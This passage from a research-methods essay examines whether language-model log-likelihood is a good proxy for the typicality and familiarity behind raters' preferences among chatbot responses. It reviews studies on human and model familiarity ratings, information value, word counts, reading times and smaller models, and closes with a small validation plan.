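These tests scored the category word and treated the item as context, but scoring a response usually means scoring the item too. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses, and calculated how readily people named each type. Eight language models then scored sentences of the form "X is a type of glass", once with the most readily named type and once with the least.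 A model was right if the first sentence had the lower perplexity.

| Difference in how readily people named the two types | Llama 3.1 70B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 59% | 47% |
| Medium | 61% | 52% |
| Large | 70% | 61% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the average model was useful only when people had a clear favourite. When the models had to list types themselves, at most about a quarter of their leading examples matched people's. How readily people name something is also only an indirect measure of how typical it is, though the two are usually correlated.

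Log-likelihood from the best model did fairly well on the clearest cases, and larger models may do better. But models seem to contain more information about typicality than their probabilities reflect. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT rated typicality directly, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64.

Ratings of single nouns are also weak evidence about whole responses, because two competent answers seldom differ only in whether they mention a robin or a penguin. Still, a whole text can be a good example of its kind because its wording is improbable. *Dark & Stormy* (Govindarajan and Biester, 2025) studied 1,778 sentences from a contest for the worst opening to a novel. Word pairs such as "indigent zucchini" suit this contest well. About 10% of the adjective–noun pairs in the entries appeared fewer than 100 times in a large collection of text, compared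 with 4% in a set of other novel openings.

However, the usual score might not pick these sentences out. The average entry had 5.1 tokens outside a base model's 1,000 most likely choices, compared with 2.0 for the average joke from other collections. But the entries were almost four times as long, so they had fewer such tokens for their length.

### Unusual or impossible

A response can have a low log-likelihood because it is original or because it makes no sense. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models at least give possible events higher probabilities than impossible ones. They used sentences that differ in one word, such as different endings to "The cure for the disease was discovered by the".

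| Ending | Possible? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes, and typical | Yes |
| patient | Yes, but unusual | Yes |
| guest | Yes, but unusual | No |
| medication | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No |

The 35 models usually gave "doctor" a higher probability than "stamp". The hardest test compared an unusual but possible ending with an impossible one related to the topic, such as "guest" with "medication". In this test, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time.

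The likely reason is that models give higher probabilities to words related to the topic, whether or not the sentence makes sense. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. None rose above chance on the hardest comparison, and the larger ones tended to get worse.

The test used just 154 pairs of sentences in English and 57 in Mandarin, and every impossible sentence gave a lifeless thing a role that only a living being could fill. It also measured the probabilities of sentences, not a model's answers to questions, so a model that gives "medication" a high probability might still answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

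Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier study with a more encouraging result. On average, GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to unusual but possible endings than to impossible ones, although both kinds were about equally related to the topic. In one example, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with leaves (possible) or water (impossible).

Two kinds of nonsense would shift the estimate of α in opposite directions in preference data. Garbled responses have low likelihoods and usually lose, so raters appear to favour probable text. But a response that combines the right vocabulary into an impossible claim can have a high likelihood and still lose, which makes raters appear to dislike probable text.

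A defender can again reply that competent answers contain neither kind of nonsense. But matching responses on correctness doesn't guarantee competence, because two HelpSteer responses that both score 0 match as well as two that both score 4. A simple check would be to repeat the regression using only pairs where both responses score 4. If α stayed close to 0.57, obvious nonsense could not explain it.

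## Other measures of familiarity and when to use them

Zhang and colleagues call the log-likelihood a "tractable proxy" for typicality bias, but a reader may still find a probable response unfamiliar. Several other measures capture the reader's sense of familiarity more directly, or separate factors that the log-likelihood combines. Most of them require more resources, and all of them need checking, as the log-likelihood does.

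### Asking people

The most direct way to measure familiarity is to ask about it. The wording matters, because a response can be familiar in one way and strange in another. For replies to "How was the film?", a researcher could ask any of these:

- How often have you come across phrases like the ones in this reply?
- Out of 100 people who saw the film, how many would make roughly this point?
- How familiar does this reply feel to you?
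- How good an example is this of a reply to that question?
- How easy was this reply to read?

The instructions also have to explain the ends of the scale. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to collecting ratings of words, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) point out that the meaning of the lowest rating should depend on the list. It can be a word raters have met but can't define if they probably know every word on the list, but it has to be a word they have never met if the list includes obscure words. Most chatbot responses contain neither kind of word, so raters using a scale designed for words would probably put nearly all responses at the top. Asking raters which of two responses has the more familiar wording avoids that problem.

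Conde and colleagues suggest starting with about 12 raters and calculating Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable the average rating is. They want a reliability of at least 0.8 and expect 10 to 20 raters to be enough in most studies. If the first group gives a lower reliability, r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the factor by which to multiply the number of raters:

k = 0.8 × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − 0.8))

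With a reliability of 0.6 from 12 raters, k is 2.67, so the study needs 32 raters. (The guide works through the same example but gets a factor of 1.6. About 19 raters would bring the reliability to only 0.7.)

The average of many people's ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree only weakly. According to Conde and colleagues, two people's ratings usually correlate at 0.2 or more. At 0.2, averaging 16 raters gives a reliability of 0.8, although only a fifth of the variation in each rater's ratings is shared with the others. The average can therefore show what readers in general find familiar but poorly predict what a particular rater finds familiar.

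Separate groups of people agree well on how familiar single words are. The MRC and Glasgow collections of familiarity ratings share 2,545 English words, and the two sets of ratings for those words have a rank correlation of 0.80.

The main drawback of human ratings is the time they take. People can rate about 1,000 individual words an hour, but a 200-token response takes most of a minute to read. At one response a minute, collecting five ratings for every response in Zhang and colleagues' 6,874 pairs would take more than 1,100 hours. Some raters will also answer carelessly or let a chatbot answer for them. Conde and colleagues recommend comparing each rater with the average of the others, and checking whether anyone's ratings match a popular chatbot's more closely than they match other people's.

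Liking a response can also affect how familiar people rate it, since someone who has just chosen it as the better one may be more inclined to call it familiar. Having one group choose and another rate familiarity prevents this, but then the ratings don't come from the people whose preferences the study is trying to explain.

To find out how common an idea is, researchers can collect answers instead of ratings. They ask 100 people the same question, group the answers that make the same point, and count the answers in each group. Different wordings of an idea therefore count together. The grouping takes judgement, and 100 people are too few to measure rare ideas.

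*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's own probabilities track such counts, at least for single words. It compares the words that people and three language models associate with a given word. The less a model's answers varied over 100 repetitions, the more typical they tended to be of people's answers (correlation −0.42). The correlation is moderate, and one-word answers avoid the complication that most ideas can be worded in many ways.

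### Asking a language model

Researchers can put the same questions to a chatbot. Conde and colleagues tested this on the 2,545 words, asking OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate each word's familiarity from 1 to 7. They sent every word as a separate query, because earlier words in a conversation can influence later ratings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the MRC ratings and 0.82 with the Glasgow ratings, so it matched each group about as well as the two groups matched each other. Training it further on some of the human ratings raised the correlation to about 0.9. (The guide calls the untuned GPT-4o-mini a "base model", but it is a chatbot.)

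The correlation depended heavily on the details of the method. It was about 0.20 lower for the best open model, Llama 3.1 8B, than for GPT-4o-mini. Leaving out the colon and quotation marks that set off the word lowered GPT-4o-mini's correlation by 0.12. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, raised the correlation by up to 0.10 compared with taking the most likely rating. GPT-4o-mini's training data may also have included the MRC and Glasgow ratings, in which case part of the match is due to memorization. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend also testing a model on newly collected ratings.

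Longer expressions are harder for a model to rate. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate how concrete 62,889 English expressions were. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 overall but at only 0.56 for 486 common idioms, partly because most idioms get similar, low ratings. GPT-4o also used the extremes of the scale more than people did, so they suggest using the rank order instead of the raw numbers.

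In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (December 2025), Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues tested three OpenAI models' familiarity ratings of metaphors such as "Lawyers are sharks". They gave the models the instructions that people had received in earlier studies, then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 gave probabilities of 0.037 to a rating of 1, 0.768 to 2 and 0.195 to 3, so its average was 2.16. The table shows the rank correlations between the models' ratings and people's.

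| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, English | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity, Italian | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Comprehensibility, English | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

When Mangiaterra and colleagues used the ChatGPT website instead of connecting directly to GPT-4o-mini, the correlations for familiarity were only 0.50 in English and 0.20 in Italian.

The models' familiarity ratings were much more consistent between two sessions, correlating at 0.98 or 0.99 over the direct connection. A researcher who checked only repeatability would have thought the ratings excellent. Metaphor doesn't fully explain the low correlations, since those for literal English sentences were only 0.53 to 0.63.

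The models' errors were largest for the metaphors people found most familiar. People treated a well-worn metaphor as an ordinary expression, but the models rated it lower, perhaps because they separate figurative from literal language too sharply. This is a serious weakness for a study of typicality bias, because the bias is supposed to make raters favour stock phrases.

In one earlier experiment, people had to decide quickly whether each of 64 metaphors made sense, and GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted their response times nearly as well as human ratings did. In another, GPT-4o's ratings predicted the N400 brain response at electrodes towards the back of the head but, unlike human ratings, not at the front.

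Chatbot ratings are cheap. Conde and colleagues put the cost of rating 100,000 words with GPT-4o-mini at $2.19, at 2025 prices. These tests used models that are now old. Newer ones may do better, but Conde and colleagues got worse results from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o, so each new model's ratings need to be checked against people's.

The greater danger is that a study replaces one proxy with another and treats their agreement as confirmation. A chatbot is trained on much the same text as a base model, so its ratings and the log-likelihood can share errors. Training on people's preferences may also have led it to associate good answers with familiar ones. Its familiarity ratings would then partly measure quality and predict preferences for that reason. Conde and colleagues advise using model ratings to supplement human ratings, not to replace them.

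### Distance from plausible alternatives

In *Information Value*, Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023) objected to scoring whole utterances by their token probabilities. They argued that different wordings of an idea compete for probability, and that a single number can't show whether a text has unusual words, grammar or content.

Information value measures how far an utterance is from other things a speaker could plausibly have said. To compute it, a researcher has a language model generate alternatives from the same context, measures the distance between the actual utterance and each alternative, and takes the average or the smallest distance. A low value means the utterance was predictable.

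Giulianelli and colleagues used three kinds of distance, which compare utterances by their words, their parts of speech and their meanings. To compare meanings, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

Suppose a model generates four replies to "How was the film?", and a researcher wants to score "It dragged on" and "It was a bit damp". A simple word distance between two replies is the share of their words that appear in only one of them. "It dragged on" and "It was too long" have seven words in total, counting "it" twice, and five appear in only one reply, so the distance is 5/7, or about 0.71. The distances in meaning in this example are invented.

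| Alternative | "It dragged on": words | "It dragged on": meaning | "It was a bit damp": words | "It was a bit damp": meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was too long | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| It was a bit slow | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| It was great | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| I loved it | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Smallest | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

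Log-likelihood could give the same low score to "It dragged on", a common complaint in less common words, and "It was a bit damp", an odd remark in ordinary words. When opinions differ, the smallest distance between a reply and the alternatives is more useful than the average, because if half of the alternatives are praise, a complaint will always be far from that half.

Giulianelli and colleagues tested the measure by comparing it with several ways of combining token surprisals. The table gives the rank correlation for the best version of each. Correlations with acceptability should be negative, since people should find surprising utterances less acceptable, and correlations with reading time should be positive.

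| Data | What people did | Information value | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | Rated how plausible the next turn was | −0.70 (meaning) | −0.51 |
| Written dialogues | Rated how plausible the next turn was | −0.58 (meaning) | −0.46 |
| Wikipedia sentences translated and back-translated | Rated acceptability | −0.23 (grammar) | −0.56 |
| Short passages | Read while a camera tracked their eyes | 0.42 (grammar) | 0.50 |
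| Passages from a mixed collection | Read one word at a time | 0.22 (words) | 0.22 |

Information value did better on dialogue, but the task favoured it. For each conversation, people rated the real next turn and nine turns drawn at random from elsewhere in the collection. Most of the random turns were presumably off the subject, which is easy to detect by measuring distance in meaning. Surprisal did far better than information value on the translated sentences, which kept roughly the same content and differed mainly in how well they expressed it. That is closer to comparing two competent chatbot answers, since both are on the subject.

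The correlations for both measures are probably too high, because Giulianelli and colleagues chose the best version of each measure for each dataset after seeing the results. Information value had more versions to choose from, including 11 ways of sampling the alternatives and set sizes from 10 to 100, but these choices made little difference to the results.

The two measures also carry different information, which is a reason to use both. For the eye-tracking passages, adding information value to a regression that already included surprisal increased the improvement over the baseline by 58%.

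Information value takes far more compute than log-likelihood because a model has to generate the alternatives. Generating 50 alternatives of 200 tokens each for 1,000 prompts takes 10 million tokens, although both responses in a pair can share the same set. The alternatives should come from a base model. If a trained assistant with mode collapse wrote them, they would be too similar, and ordinary replies would look strange. Giulianelli and colleagues tested single sentences and turns of conversation, so the measure still needs testing on responses of several paragraphs, which can resemble each other in some parts and differ completely in others.

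### Counting words, phrases and topics

Counts are the simplest way to find out whether a wording is common. If "bit" occurs a million times in a collection of text and "bit long" occurs 8,000 times, the probability of "long" after "bit" is 0.008. If "bit damp" never occurs, the researcher can use the overall frequency of "damp" instead, scaled down. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over a response gives a score comparable to the per-token log-likelihood.

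Michaelov and Levy got their counts from infini-gram, a tool that searches text collections of up to trillions of tokens. Collection size hardly mattered for counts of single words and pairs, which matched reading times best. For sequences of three to five words, larger collections generally gave a worse match. Counts from C4, a cleaned collection of general web pages, matched reading times better than its size would suggest. Michaelov and Levy think this may be because the other collections contain more books and scientific articles, or more heavily filtered web pages. Researchers should therefore look for text that resembles what their raters read, even if the collection is smaller.

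Counts have an advantage over a large model when responses state facts, because they don't reflect whether a statement is true. "City of Memphis" is presumably more common than "city of Tupelo", so pair counts would rate the wrong answer about Elvis Presley's birthplace as more familiar, as many readers would. With counts, a researcher can also see which phrase produced a low score.

But counts ignore nearly all the context. By counts, "Ouagadougou" is surprising even in a reply to a question about the capital of Burkina Faso, and counts can't be used to tell that a reply is off the subject. Counts of events also suffer from reporting bias, which *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes as the gap between what is frequent in text and what is likely in the world, which arises because writers rarely mention the obvious. People open doors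 far more often than they break them down, but a novelist has more reason to mention breaking one down. The log-likelihood has the same weakness, since a base model learns from the same writing.

For named people, places and things, Wikipedia page views measure popularity more directly than log-likelihood does, because they count how often people looked something up. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the average log-probability that 22 language models gave to the names alone. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, and was stronger for larger models. So a name's log-likelihood reflects its popularity, but far from perfectly.

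Wikipedia page views could help when one answer recommends Paris and the other Tbilisi. Adding the difference in views to the preference regression would show how much of α comes from the city's popularity. Popularity is also fairly distinct from correctness. In two of the same paper's question sets, about half of the correct answers scored below 0.1 on its normalised popularity scale, and correct answers were often less popular than the wrong options. But many ideas have no Wikipedia page, and a news story can raise views of an obscure page for a week.

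### Reading times and eye movements

Reading times show how easily people take in a text without relying on their opinion of it. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2026) used reading times to test whether readability scores measure ease of reading. They tracked the eyes of 638 adults reading paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles. Of these adults, 278 had learned English as a second language. Teachers had simplified each article, and each person read a random mix of original and simplified paragraphs. About 106 people read each version of a paragraph.

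For every paragraph, Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated how much easier people found the simplified version, judging by how long they looked at the words, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes moved back. They then checked whether a readability score changed by a corresponding amount:

correlation of (score of original − score of simplified) with (reading measure of original − reading measure of simplified)

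Comparing two versions of the same paragraph keeps differences in subject from affecting the result.

Most readability scores did badly in a test that covered old formulas based on word and sentence length, two commercial systems used in American education, and six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, and newer methods were no better than older ones. Average surprisal from a small base model tended to do best. Word length, word frequency and the model's uncertainty about the next word also did well. The pattern was similar for native speakers and second-language readers.

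This is some of the best evidence for using log-likelihood to measure ease of reading, especially when two texts say the same thing. It also shows that chatbot ratings need to be checked separately for each question. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted how quickly people understood metaphors, but chatbots' readability ratings hardly predicted how easily people read news articles.

Surprisal doesn't capture everything that made the simplified text easier, though. Simplification lowered average surprisal from 5.01 to 4.77 bits per word, and native speakers spent 12 milliseconds less on each word they looked at. An earlier estimate based on GPT-2 was 2 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, the drop in surprisal would account for only about half a millisecond. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the time saved came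 from other changes, such as shorter words and sentences.

Eye tracking needs special equipment and many readers for each text, which makes it impractical for thousands of chatbot responses. Self-paced reading is cheaper because people can do it on their own computers, but it is less natural. With either method, knowledge of the subject also affects reading, and people may read slowly because they are interested or quickly because they are bored. A fast reading time therefore can't establish that the wording was familiar.

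Asking readers directly also has problems. Gruteke Klein and colleagues note that researchers have seldom measured how well people agree when rating readability, and that agreement was low in a study that did.

### Smaller and limited models

Since large models predict rare words and facts better than people can, a researcher might instead score responses with a weaker model, such as one with few parameters, one saved after about two billion tokens of training, or one that can use only the last few dozen tokens. All of these take less compute to run than Zhang and colleagues' 405-billion-parameter scorer. Pythia 70M, the model behind Gruteke Klein and colleagues' main results, is small enough to run on a laptop.

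How much the choice of model matters depends on the comparison. Gruteke Klein and colleagues repeated their analysis with 31 more models of up to 13 billion parameters. Across sentences with different content, the models that were worse at predicting text were clearly better at predicting ease of reading. This advantage was much smaller when they compared the original and simplified versions of the same sentence, and it disappeared for backward eye movements.

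This is probably because both versions usually mention the same names and facts, so a large model's extra knowledge mostly cancels out. Almost any base model should therefore work for pairs of rewritten responses with the same content. Ordinary preference pairs differ in content, so a weak model is a valuable check for them.

Weak models match people's sentence completions less well than larger models do, and their scores may not reflect that a response is off topic. If a model can use only the last 30 tokens, it has no access to the question by the second or third sentence of the response. Its score then measures how ordinary the phrasing is, not whether the answer was expected.

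Using both a small and a large model may be more informative than choosing one. A researcher could include the small model's log-likelihood in the preference regression, along with how much higher the large model's is. That difference should be greatest for facts, rare names and text copied from far back in the prompt. If it predicts raters' choices better than the small model's log-likelihood does, familiar phrasing is probably not the main thing raters favour.

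### Choosing a measure

| Question | Best measure | Cheaper substitute | Main risk of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this wording common? | Counts of words and pairs in text like the raters' own reading | Log-likelihood from a small base model | It also reflects how expected the content is |
| Is this idea common? | The share of 100 people who give the same answer | Information value based on meaning, or page views for named things | The model's alternatives may not match what people would say, and most ideas have no page |
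| Will this rater find it familiar? | That rater's own judgement | Ratings from people of similar age, expertise and first language | Individuals differ even within a group |
| Is it a good example of its kind? | Typicality ratings from 10 to 20 people | A chatbot's typicality ratings, checked against people's | It may confuse typical with good |
| Is it easy to read? | Reading times | Average surprisal | It misses difficult grammar and unfamiliar subjects |

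### A small validation plan

Researchers who have already used log-likelihood can check it against human judgement without starting again. The plan below uses pairs like the equally correct ones from HelpSteer.

1. Draw 300 pairs at random. Choosing only pairs with large gaps in log-likelihood would make the measure look better than it is.
2. Recruit people who have not rated the responses for quality. Show them both responses in random order and ask which has the more familiar wording, on a seven-point scale.
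3. Start with 12 raters per pair and add more until the reliability of the average reaches 0.8.
4. Correlate the average judgement with the gap in per-token log-likelihood.
5. Fit the preference regression again with both measures as predictors.

With 16 raters per pair, the study needs 4,800 judgements. At two minutes each, that is 160 hours of work.

Three hundred pairs are enough for a useful estimate of the correlation. If it comes out at 0.40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.49. Because the ratings contain some noise, with a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect measure would correlate with them at only √0.8, or about 0.89. Dividing 0.40 by 0.89 corrects for that noise and gives 0.45. Squaring this gives 0.20, so log-likelihood would account for about a fifth of the real variation in familiarity.

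The new regression, for equally correct responses, is:

log-odds that A beats B = α × (gap in log-likelihood) + φ × (gap in rated familiarity)

Here φ measures how strongly raters favour the wording that other people find familiar. Three hundred pairs are too few for this step. Zhang and colleagues' standard error for α was 0.073 with 6,874 pairs, which implies about 0.35 with 300. An estimate of 0.57 would then have a confidence interval of −0.12 to 1.26. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error should fall to about 0.15, allowing for the overlap between the two predictors, but the rating would take more than 1,000 hours. It makes sense to check the correlation first and collect the larger sample only if the result is inconclusive. A chatbot could rate the remaining pairs if its judgements matched people's on the first 300, though Conde and colleagues advise against relying on model ratings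 for items that no person has rated.

If α falls close to zero and φ is clearly positive, log-likelihood was standing in for familiarity. α is unlikely to fall all the way to zero, because the ratings measure familiarity imperfectly. With a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.40, log-likelihood would keep about a quarter of its original coefficient even if only familiarity mattered. If α stays near 0.57 and φ is close to zero, raters favour something else to which base models assign high probability, such as clearer explanations or copied text.
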